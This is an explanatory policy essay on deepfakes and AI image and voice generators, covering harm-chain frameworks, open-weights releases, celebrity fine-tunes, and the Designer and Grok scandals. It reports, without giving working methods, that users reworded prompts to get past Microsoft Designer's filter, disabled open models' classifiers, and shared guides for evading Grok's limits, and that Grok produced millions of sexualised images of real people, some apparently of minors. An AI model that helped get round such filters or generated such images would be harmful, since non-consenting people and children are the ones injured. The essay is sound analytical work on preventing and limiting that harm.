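# Synthetic media after open image generators: from preventing deepfakes to limiting their harm

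## What do prevention and mitigation mean for synthetic media?

Synthetic media are images, video and audio that AI has made or altered. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an AI app to turn an ordinary photo from her Instagram account into a fake nude and spread it on Snapchat. Berry told a US Senate committee that removing the pictures from the platform took eight and a half months and that she expected to keep fearing they would resurface (*Testimony of Ms. Elliston Berry*, 2024).

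The picture was a deepfake, which is synthetic media that realistically shows an identifiable person doing or saying something they did not. Deepfakes can be non-sexual and consensual, as when a studio dubs an actor into Spanish in the actor's own voice with the actor's agreement. Some definitions require a lack of consent, including the one in *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a proposal for a legal ban from the campaign group Control AI. The picture of Berry was, more specifically, an intimate deepfake, a sexual or nude deepfake of someone who did not consent to it. A nudification tool is a service or app that produces such fakes from ordinary photographs. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual abuse imagery of children, whether recorded by a camera or generated by a computer.

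### How the generators work

Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which made synthetic pictures a mass product, are all diffusion models. To build one, a developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains a neural network to estimate the noise. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the network as a function, ε(x, t, c), where x is the noisy picture, t is the noising step, and c is the caption, which a separate text encoder has turned into numbers. The network's error is the squared difference between the estimated noise and the real noise.

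Generation runs the process backwards. The system starts from pure noise and subtracts the network's estimate of the noise over dozens of steps. The user's prompt replaces the caption, so each step brings the image closer to what the prompt describes. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different image. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which reduces the computing it needs. Newer generators also accept photographs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes one, built into a chat model, that can take in images and transform them.

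A voice cloner is a text-to-speech system that imitates a particular speaker. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) divides such systems into three parts. Text analysis works out how the words should sound. An acoustic model then sets the rhythm, the intonation and the timbre that distinguishes one voice from another, and a vocoder turns the result into a sound wave. Some cloners need further training on recordings of the target's speech, lasting from a few seconds to about five minutes. Others need no further training, because a speaker encoder extracts the characteristics of a voice from one short clip and passes them to the rest of the system.

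Either kind of generator can be released as a closed model or an open one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes the two by how much control the developer has over their use. People can use a closed model only through its developer's website or programming interface, so the developer can refuse a request or shut out a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* documentation describes checks on the written request, on any image the user uploads, and on the finished picture before the user sees it. Anyone can download an open model's trained parameters, or weights, and run and change the model on their own machine without the developer's oversight. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was the most important open model.

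Its users could also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on pictures of their choosing. A fine-tuned variant might be better at drawing cows or might reproduce one person's face. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 variants on public download sites that depicted identifiable people, including some Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

### From development to impact

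*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI systems lead to harm in five steps. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to various users (diffusion), and one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm. If the use succeeds, it causes an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a language model to write deceptive emails (use), gets into a company's files (initial harm) and sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state (impact).

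Interventions are classified by the step they come before. Prevention comes before development or diffusion and limits which capabilities people build and who can get them. Mitigation assumes the capability is available and reduces the resulting harm. It includes avoidance, which makes harmful use less likely, defence, which stops a use from succeeding, and remedy, which limits the damage afterward. Bernardi and colleagues call prevention "capability-modifying" interventions and mitigation "adaptation". They borrow the second term from climate policy, where "mitigation" means cutting emissions at the source and so corresponds to prevention here.

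Berry's case passes through every step.

| Step | What happened | What could act before it | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Developers built an image generator and a nudification tool | Training data without sexual images; a refusal to build the tool | Prevention |
| Diffusion | The tool reached a schoolboy | Model filters; bans on nudification tools | Prevention |
| Use | He made fake nudes of Berry and eight friends | Criminal penalties; school rules | Avoidance |
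| Initial harm | Classmates received the pictures on Snapchat | Detection that blocks an upload | Defence |
| Impact | Fear, self-blame, dread that the pictures will return | Takedown; victim support; damages | Remedy |

Bernardi and colleagues put penalties in the third row, even though courts impose them after the harm, because penalties mainly serve to deter future offenders. There was little to deter the boy in this case. According to Berry's mother, in *Testimony of Mrs. Anna McAdams* (2024), the school board said that nothing in its code of conduct covered an AI offence. The boy faced a misdemeanour charge and got probation, with his record to be wiped at 18. He had also told friends that he wanted to "go out with a bang", so it is doubtful that a stiffer penalty would have deterred him.

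Everyone in the girls' social circle had seen the pictures within 24 hours, so a detector could have helped only by stopping them at upload or very soon after.

Remedy came slowly. McAdams testified that Snapchat had answered neither the sheriff's warrant nor her own requests, and that the accounts came down only after the office of Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company. The Texas Tribune reported that Cruz later called Berry "the impetus" for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law prohibits sharing intimate images without consent, which is avoidance, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, which is remedy. As Berry herself pointed out, removal does not delete the pictures from other people's phones. Support for victims can continue after removal. *This teen was targeted by deepfake nudes*, a CNN story by Duffy, describes an online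 course that Berry later helped create for students, parents and school staff.

The rows of the table overlap. A developer who puts a watermark (a hidden signal that a matching detector can find) into every picture acts at the start of the chain, but the benefit comes later, when a platform detects the signal. The initial harm could also be the making of the picture rather than its arrival on Snapchat, and blocking the upload would then be a remedy. Bernardi and colleagues say that the same events can fit the steps in several equally valid ways. They offer the chain as an aid to brainstorming and don't claim that any particular measure works.

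They argue for mitigation because prevention gets harder with time. Training costs fall, more organisations can build a given capability, some of them will release it without safeguards, and people with access to the weights can often remove the safeguards that exist. Mitigation also takes time to build, and the time available is the gap between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

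### The trade-off between use and misuse

Even when prevention succeeds, it can also block legitimate uses. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) observe that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI hinders good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. At the time, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Prompt filters can also miss harmful requests, such as a violent scene described indirectly, and block innocent ones, such as a swimmer's request that includes "breast stroke." Anderljung and Hazell thought such filters would probably block more innocent requests than harmful ones.

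They suggest judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses the restriction catches ÷ share of good uses it catches) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a good use)

If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in a thousand is abusive, and that a filter blocks 90% of abusive requests and 1% of the rest. The filter then blocks about 0.09 abusive requests for every innocent one, so it is worth having only if an average misuse does at least eleven times as much harm as an average innocent use does good. Most people would accept that an intimate deepfake does that much more harm than a picture of a politician in a hat does good, but they might not accept it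 for mild mockery of a public figure. There is no common unit for these harms and benefits, so the formula is mainly useful for showing what a disagreement is about. It also explains why a quite accurate filter can still block mostly innocent requests, since these far outnumber the abusive ones.

Restricting a general image generator blocks far more legitimate use than restricting a nudification tool. The generator has millions of harmless uses, and a rule against depicting real people blocks satire as well as abuse. OpenAI later replaced its blanket restrictions on public figures with an opt-out, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. A nudification tool has almost no legitimate use, and Anderljung and Hazell cite such software as a capability that "we simply should prefer not to exist".

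For everything in between, they would generally rather act late in the chain, because a platform or a court can see what someone made and how they used it, and the developer often cannot. Miotti and Wasil want action at every step, especially the early ones. They argue that a handful of companies build the models while billions of people could make a deepfake, and that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it. Both points seem right. Acting later gives regulators much more information about what users intend, but leaves them with far too many actors to regulate.

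American states have mostly chosen to intervene late in the process. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five that explicitly target technology companies or other technology actors. Most of the rest target the individuals who make, request or share the images.

### Deception and depiction

Some deepfakes do harm because people believe them. A scammer can use a cloned voice to get money from a grandparent who thinks a grandchild is calling. In Bernardi and colleagues' example of election manipulation, the initial harm is that voters come to hold false beliefs. Labeling material as AI-made directly addresses this harm by deception, because a voter who knows that a speech is fake has less reason to hold it against the candidate. The label must reach viewers, and they must trust it. Public figures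 can also deceive people by dismissing genuine recordings as fakes, an advantage that legal scholars call the liar's dividend. Proof that a recording is genuine helps counter such claims.

Harm by depiction comes from the existence and circulation of the image, so the victim is hurt even if everyone who sees it knows that a machine made it. Berry's classmates knew enough within the week to ask the boy why he was doing it, but the girls were still harmed. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that the US Senate passed on January 13, 2026, includes the finding that these harms "are not mitigated through labels". The bill would let victims sue people who knowingly make, share or solicit such images for $150,000 or more in fixed damages. Its definition applies regardless of what a label or the surrounding context indicates about the image's authenticity.

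Oddly, the same definition covers only forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image, so it still depends on believability. Ding and colleagues point out that the face-swaps of the 2010s were cruder than today's fakes but still did extreme harm to the women in them, which suggests that realism is a poor measure of harm.

Many intimate deepfakes do both kinds of harm. McAdams worried about what would happen when the girls applied for college or a job. An admissions officer who came across the pictures might well think they were real. A label that stayed attached would help prevent that mistake, but it would do nothing about the classmates or the loss of control over their own bodies that victims describe.

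The distinction changes what detection is useful for. With a suspected election fake, the main question is whether AI made it. With an intimate image, a moderator needs to know whether the person shown consented to it, which a detector cannot determine. Marks in the file may still help. Anderljung and Hazell describe fingerprints that link an image to the particular copy of the model that produced it, and so to a user. That would give the police a suspect, and it would give others thinking of making such an image of a classmate some reason to expect that they could be identified.

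## How did open models overtake the restrictions on image and voice generators?

People were sharing deepfake tools freely more than four years before the leading image companies had much to restrict. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who opened a forum of that name on November 2, 2017 for swapping the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum 97 days later, on February 7, 2018, but the founder's code remained available on GitHub, a code-sharing site. By 2019 one face-swapping project there had about 20,000 "stars" (users' marks of approval), as many as some industrial software. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by a company that sold deepfake detection, reported these figures. It also found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic.

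Most face-swapping programs still required some coding and a powerful graphics processor, and one paid service needed 250 photos of the target and two days of processing. DeepNude, an early nudification tool, took 30 seconds per picture. Its makers put it online on June 23, 2019. The news site Motherboard wrote about it on June 27, and the rush of downloads took DeepNude's website down within a day. The makers then withdrew the tool, saying that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high".

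Withdrawing DeepNude ended its makers' sales of copies but did little to stop it from spreading. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* noted that the program would still work for anyone who had a copy. Ajder and colleagues found strangers repackaging it on file-sharing sites and two new paid services advertising a better version. That July, the makers sold the program itself to an anonymous buyer. GitHub said it would ban copies, but Quartz reported that some were still there afterward.

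### How OpenAI and Google held back

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on April 6, 2022. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 image generator creates fantastic images from text-based descriptions* (2022), only vetted people could test it, its pictures carried a watermark, and it would not draw a recognisable face from a name.

Some of the limits were in the model itself. OpenAI's engineers trained classifiers to detect violent and sexual images, starting with a few hundred examples each of images that did and did not show such content. People labeled the difficult cases, and the engineers retrained the classifiers and ran them over a dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. They set the threshold to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant removing many good ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule. OpenAI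 said it preferred this kind of error because it is much harder to make a model forget something than to teach it something new with more training.

Even this filter impaired legitimate use. Captions containing the word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the filtered data, compared with 6% for "man", perhaps because web pictures of women are more often sexualised or because the classifiers were biased. The filtered version of an earlier test model drew chief executives almost exclusively as men. OpenAI corrected most of the imbalance by giving the under-represented pictures more weight in training.

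OpenAI built the other limits into the service around the model. Its software checked prompts and uploads, and the company said it rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of public figures. OpenAI also limited access manually. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that 23 outside researchers had probed the system for flaws and advised releasing it only to trusted users, and that about 400 people could use it at first. Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced on May 18 that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. OpenAI was still asking early users not to share realistic pictures that included faces.

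These limits seem to have held. Jang reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. The figure counts only what the systems detected, and OpenAI had picked most of the users. Anecdotal evidence from outside OpenAI also suggests that the limits worked. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote that they knew of no clear case of DALL-E 2 producing particularly offensive content for a user. They cited Reddit users who had tried crafty wording and often lost their accounts for it.

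Google went further when it presented its own generator, Imagen, in May 2022. Google Research's *Imagen* stated that the company would publish neither the code nor a public demo. Preventing misuse such as deepfakes was only one reason. Google was also concerned about the model's quality and fairness, because part of the training data was known to contain pornography and racist slurs, and early tests showed a bias toward lighter skin and gender stereotypes about jobs. The Next Web (2022) quoted the team's conclusion that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time".

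OpenAI had foreseen that restricting its own product might not limit the technology elsewhere. It warned in a risk document, quoted by Vox, that demonstrating DALL-E 2 could lead others to invest more in similar systems. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some colleagues had wanted to release the system because others were catching up.

### 138 days

One of those others was Stability AI, a startup little known in the field before that summer. In the second week of August 2022, it gave its generator, Stable Diffusion, to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, an entry dated August 17, records reports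 that someone leaked the model on the forum 4chan before its public release date and that users there made sexual deepfakes of celebrities.

The public release followed on August 22 (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). Anyone with a good enough graphics card could now run the model at home.

That release came 138 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on April 6. Casper and colleagues count 131 days because they start from April 13, when OpenAI published its technical paper. If we treat DALL-E 2 as the first appearance of the capability, the adaptation buffer lasted about four and a half months. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law almost three years after the buffer ended.

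Casper and colleagues partly blame OpenAI for how quickly an open image generator followed DALL-E 2. OpenAI proved that such a system was possible and published many details of how it worked. Its report on risks barely mentioned imitators, although others had already copied its text model GPT-3. Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a main inspiration for Stable Diffusion. But the compression method that reduces the computing power Stable Diffusion needs came from a separate group of researchers in Germany and at the company Runway, who had published it in December 2021. More secrecy at OpenAI might have slowed the investment, but it could not have kept this method secret. By September 2022 there were also generators from Google and Meta and a free imitation called DALL-E Mini, so someone else would probably have released an open model of similar quality. Casper and colleagues accept that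 such tools were "probably always inevitable" but object to the speed, since each month of delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to catch up.

### Did competition make OpenAI loosen its rules?

OpenAI relaxed its limits on faces twice in 2022, once before and once after the release of Stable Diffusion. Around June 21, it let testers generate and share realistic faces of nonexistent people but continued to block public figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) attributed the change to two new safety measures. OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list on July 20, according to its *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

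The second change came four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reported on September 20 that users could upload and alter photos of real people. OpenAI said it had improved its detection of misuse and mentioned requests from filmmakers and a reconstructive surgeon who showed patients their likely results. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported the end of DALL-E's waiting list on September 28.

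In *Text-to-image AI*, Farid (2022), a computer scientist who specialises in image forensics, connects the two events, writing that Stability AI made Google's and OpenAI's choices "largely irrelevant" and that OpenAI lowered its guardrails on recognisable people shortly afterward. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence of cause, because OpenAI had been loosening its restrictions since June and had planned from the start to admit more people in stages. Competition may well have sped up the September change without being the reason for it.

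Farid's other claim holds for determined abusers, who could use the open model, but less well for everyone else. Most people use whatever service is most convenient, and a closed one with loose rules can cause great harm without open models, as happened when users made sexual images with xAI's chatbot Grok in the winter of 2025–26.

### Why the limits did not travel with the weights

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards, a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use and a safety classifier that was on by default and removed unwanted pictures. According to the same announcement, users could readily adjust the classifier's settings. Casper and colleagues judged that the classifier did not work very well and that anyone could disable it.

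A better classifier would have had the same weakness, because it would still be a separate program from the generator. The generator makes the picture, and the classifier determines whether the user sees it. OpenAI runs both programs on its own servers, but people who run them on a home computer can leave out the classifier. If DALL-E 2 could be downloaded, hardly any of its limits would remain.

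| Limit | Where it acts | Once people have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list, account bans | The company's sign-up system | Disappears, since a copy needs no account |
| Checks on prompts and uploads | The company's servers | Disappears unless the user installs such checks |
| Classifier on finished pictures | A program that runs after the generator | The user decides whether it runs |
| Licence terms | The user's promise | Still binding in law, but nobody sees a breach in private |
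| Filtered training data | The weights themselves | Remains until someone trains the missing content back in |

Only the last of these is part of the file that people download, and users can undo even that. OpenAI preferred to remove too much training data because it could always teach the model more later, but anyone who downloads an open model can also teach it more.

Releasing the weights to a vetted group first only delays the problem, because one careless or hostile recipient can make them public. If, to use invented numbers, each of 1,000 researchers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After a leak, the developer can delete its own copy and ask hosts to delete theirs, but it cannot reach copies on private machines. DeepNude's makers had learned this with a single-purpose app. Stable Diffusion was a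 general generator that thousands of programmers wanted for innocent reasons, so far more people had reason to keep and improve it.

### Version 2.0 and the users who stayed behind

Stability AI tried to correct course three months later with version 2.0, released on November 24, 2022. The new model made larger and better pictures but was much worse at depicting nudity and celebrities. The company had removed sexual images from the training data, and a change in how the system encodes text had weakened its ability to imitate celebrities and artists' styles. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that a model able to draw both children and pornography could combine them, so the company had to remove one.

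Many users were angry. Creative Bloq (2022) collected complaints that the company had crippled the model, that its filter had also caught classical paintings, and that a model cannot draw well what is missing from its training data. One user told the others not to panic, because somebody would soon restore the missing content. Mostaque similarly told his critics that people could fine-tune sexual content back in, The Decoder reported. This was a fair reply to a charge of censorship, but he was also conceding that the filter would not stop anyone willing to do some extra work.

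Stability AI released version 2.1 thirteen days after 2.0. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) said the company had listened to users and adjusted the filter so that it still removed adult content but threw out fewer harmless pictures.

Users could keep using older models instead of either version. Hawkins and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5, which predates the filtering, still drew more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face about two years later. It and a later model called XL were the most popular Stable Diffusion models there, ahead of the version 2 line. We can't tell from the downloads how many people wanted unfiltered images, because automated systems account for an unknown share and an older model with thousands of add-ons is attractive for many purposes. But a safer open model has to compete with its predecessor, whereas the company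 behind a closed model can switch the old version off.

### What people built on the open models

Hawkins and colleagues measured one result of this freedom. They used the programming interface of a popular site for sharing image models to collect every variant that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. The 34,439 variants had been downloaded 14,908,183 times, or about 430 times each on average. The earliest dated from November 2022, when the site opened and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

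A fairly small group uploaded many of the variants. The variants came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975, while half had shared only one. Money does not seem to have been the motive, at least on the site itself, where tips for these variants totaled roughly $1,500.

The researchers then examined a smaller set more closely. They took 15,349 reasonably popular variants from two families of open models, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, on that site and on Hugging Face. They read each name and description and judged by hand whether the variant was meant to depict a real person. They counted 2,083 that were, and 2,008 of those (96.4%) depicted women. Variants of women also drew 98% of the downloads. (The 96% in the 2019 survey measures something else, the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic.)

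The problem worsened after Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. Deepfakes made up 29% of the Flux variants in the sample, against 7% for Stable Diffusion. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this mostly to a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights frozen and trains only a small add-on. Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures of a person, and according to one tutorial, training could produce results in 15 minutes on a single graphics card. These low requirements are why the "celebrities" depicted came to include people with modest Instagram followings.

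The study's largest limitation is that the researchers, for ethical reasons, generated no images, so they can show what people offered and downloaded but not what they made with it. It is unknown how many of the 15 million downloads led to an intimate deepfake. Only 77 of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "nude", though 14.5% were tagged "sexy", and the site's rules against suggestive depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. However, 14 of the 100 most downloaded variants depicted adult film performers, which suggests that sexual use was common.

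The tag is also unreliable, because uploaders choose it and may use it wrongly or not at all. The 96% figure comes from a hand-checked sample that the researchers selected by model name and popularity, so it does not directly describe the full 34,439. The count also excludes files that people keep on their own machines or trade in private groups. The figure of 35,000 is therefore probably too low as a measure of the spread of deepfake-making tools, and it can hardly be used to estimate the number of victims.

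### Voice cloning followed a different order

Voice cloning spread gradually, with open, commercial and withheld systems overlapping and a rough open version arriving early. In April 2017 the Montreal startup Lyrebird published imitations of Donald Trump and Barack Obama and said it could copy a voice from one minute of recording. In June 2018 Google researchers published a method that needed only a few seconds of speech, but they did not release the model. Corentin Jemine, a master's student in Belgium, released a free implementation of the method in 2019, though its output sounded noticeably artificial. That same year Ajder and colleagues found one downloadable voice-cloning app and a freelancer who charged $10 for every 50 words, or around $60 for a two-minute speech.

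Good voice clones became easy to get in January 2023, when ElevenLabs opened its service to the public. Within days, 4chan users were making celebrities' voices read out racist and violent text, and the company moved cloning behind a paid account. The same month, Microsoft presented VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker from three seconds of audio, but did not release it. Meta also withheld its Voicebox model in June 2023, citing the risk of misuse. On March 29, 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which needed 15 seconds of audio, but gave access only to a small group of partners. It also urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, a safeguard against the cloning tools already available elsewhere.

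In September 2023, about eight months after Microsoft announced VALL-E, the startup Coqui released the weights of XTTS, a voice cloner that also needed only a few seconds of speech. Coqui closed a few months later, but its model remained available. In August 2025, Microsoft openly released VibeVoice, a speech generator for long conversations. It pulled the code in early September because people had used it in ways Microsoft had not intended, but other users had already made copies.

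By 2026, the voice-cloning capability that Microsoft withheld in 2023 was available as a free download. In January, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS, a family of open models that can clone a voice from about three seconds of audio, under a licence that permits commercial use. Closed services may still sound better, but the advantage that matters for phone scams is that the companies running them can ask for proof of consent and record who made each clip. Those safeguards are absent when someone runs a model on their own computer.

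## Do the safeguards on commercial generators still matter?

If Farid is right that Stable Diffusion made the big companies' choices irrelevant, a company gains little by restricting its generator, because anyone it turns away can download an open model. Two scandals test this claim because they involved closed generators and happened when open ones had been free for well over a year.

### The Taylor Swift pictures

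In the last week of January 2024, sexually explicit AI pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter. The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours. X then blocked searches for her name for a couple of days.

The news site 404 Media traced the pictures to a group on the messaging app Telegram whose members made sexual images of famous women. Among other tools, they used Microsoft Designer, a free commercial generator that ran on DALL-E 3, the successor to the model OpenAI had guarded closely in 2022. Designer blocked plain requests for nude pictures of named people, but members shared reworded requests that got past the filter.

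The evidence for this link is what group members wrote and posted, not any technical trace in the files. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the pictures, but it added protections to Designer within days, which suggests it took the reports seriously.

Stable Diffusion had been available for 17 months by then, and its users didn't have to get around a filter. The group still used Microsoft's product, probably because it needed no installation or graphics card and produced good images.

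### What Grok allowed

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X at the time. In August 2025, xAI gave Grok's own website a "Spicy Mode" that could produce nudity. Grok also has an account on X that replies publicly when users address it in a post. Requests for Grok to undress people in photographs grew through December, and on December 29, according to The Independent, X launched a feature for altering real photos.

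On December 31, Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026).

A user only had to reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the altered picture appeared under the original. The European research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests to Grok and found that 95% were replies to other people's posts and that 83% of the requesters appeared to be men. It stressed in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that users had not needed to circumvent anything, unlike the Telegram group that used Designer. Grok also accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor, according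 to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a Washington Post report that xAI's safety team for Grok had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

### Two limits and a side door

On January 9, 2026 (January 8 in some accounts), X limited image generation with Grok on its platform to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterward. If those users had kept making images at the same rate, the restriction alone would have cut output by almost four-fifths. Conger and colleagues confirm that the number of images fell significantly. AI Forensics objected that X was charging for the capability instead of removing it.

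X added a technical block on January 14 and said that nobody could now use Grok's X account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

AI Forensics found that 53% of the Grok images it sampled on X between December 25 and January 1 showed people in minimal attire. By January 13–14 the share was below 10%. The second measurement coincided with the technical block, so at least part of the drop probably came earlier, from the paywall, unannounced changes by X or users losing interest. There was no comparison group to separate these causes. Grok was still refusing most bikini requests a week later, so the improvement outlasted the craze in at least one respect.

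Neither limit applied to Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics and the magazine Wired had reported on January 7 that people were using these to make material showing full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than the pictures on X. AI Forensics later examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained such material, some of it showing people who looked like minors. These conversations may not have been typical, so the finding does not show that most Grok conversations were sexual. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child abuse imagery, also said that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

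People could still get around Grok's restrictions in June. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a Wired investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, while guides to evading the restrictions circulated in public.

### How many images?

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output on X was sexualised.

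| Who counted | Output covered | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 4.6 million images, December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million; about 23,000 showing children |
| The New York Times | 4.4 million images, December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 from January 1–7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
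| AI Forensics | Images from December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

The groups used AI models to sort the pictures, and Times reporters checked a selection by hand. The gaps between 41%, 53% and 65% are too large to come from chance, since CCDH's 65% is based on 20,000 randomly chosen images and has a sampling error of less than one percentage point. Differences in definition explain much more. The Times left out men and children and called its figure conservative, while CCDH's definition could include an ordinary beach picture. CCDH is also a campaign group that Musk has sued, but even the lowest figure, the Times's 41%, is very large.

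The estimate for children depends on far fewer pictures. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the underlying counts of 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, of which 101 probably showed children. That is 0.505% of 20,000, and CCDH scaled it up to 23,338 images. The usual 95% margin for a share p in a random sample of n is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.00505 × 0.99495 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.00098

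The true share is therefore probably between about 0.41% and 0.60%, or 18,800 to 27,900 of the images in CCDH's total. The range extends about a fifth above and below the estimate.

This range covers only sampling error. It leaves out mistakes in judging age from a picture, which is hard even for people. If the software mistook one in 500 of the sexualised adults for a child and no reviewer noticed, that would account for about 26 of the 101 cases. If it mistook children for adults, CCDH would have missed some of them. The range also doesn't cover images made in the app.

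CCDH did not establish consent either. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the original photos or the requests, so a woman who asked Grok to put her in a bikini would count the same as one whose ex-boyfriend did. AI Forensics found a high share of requests under other people's posts, which suggests that many of the pictures were made without consent, but that share doesn't show how many, and nobody has counted the victims.

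Some later accounts omit these cautions. Vergnolle writes that Grok users made "at least 23,000" CSAM images, which presents the middle of the range as its minimum and treats every sexualised picture of a child, including one in swimwear, as CSAM. Some of the pictures may well be illegal, but the count doesn't show how many.

The limits on generating new images did not remove those already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on January 15, a day after the technical block. Some images from removed posts could still be opened through their direct URLs.

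### What regulators achieved

Governments that blocked the service acted fastest. Malaysia and Indonesia did so on January 12, two days before X's technical block, and some bans ended after the company added safety measures, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). The timing suggests that the threat of losing whole markets helped push X to act, but investigations in several countries and bad press also put pressure on the company.

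The investigations have been slower. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on January 12. On February 3 it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government decisions. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that on October 14 it narrowed the remaining case, against X, to the company's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it had not issued even a provisional finding.

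The European Commission ordered X on January 8 to keep its internal documents on Grok and opened a formal case on January 26 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle points out that X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. The case was still undecided in early December 2026, when a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect.

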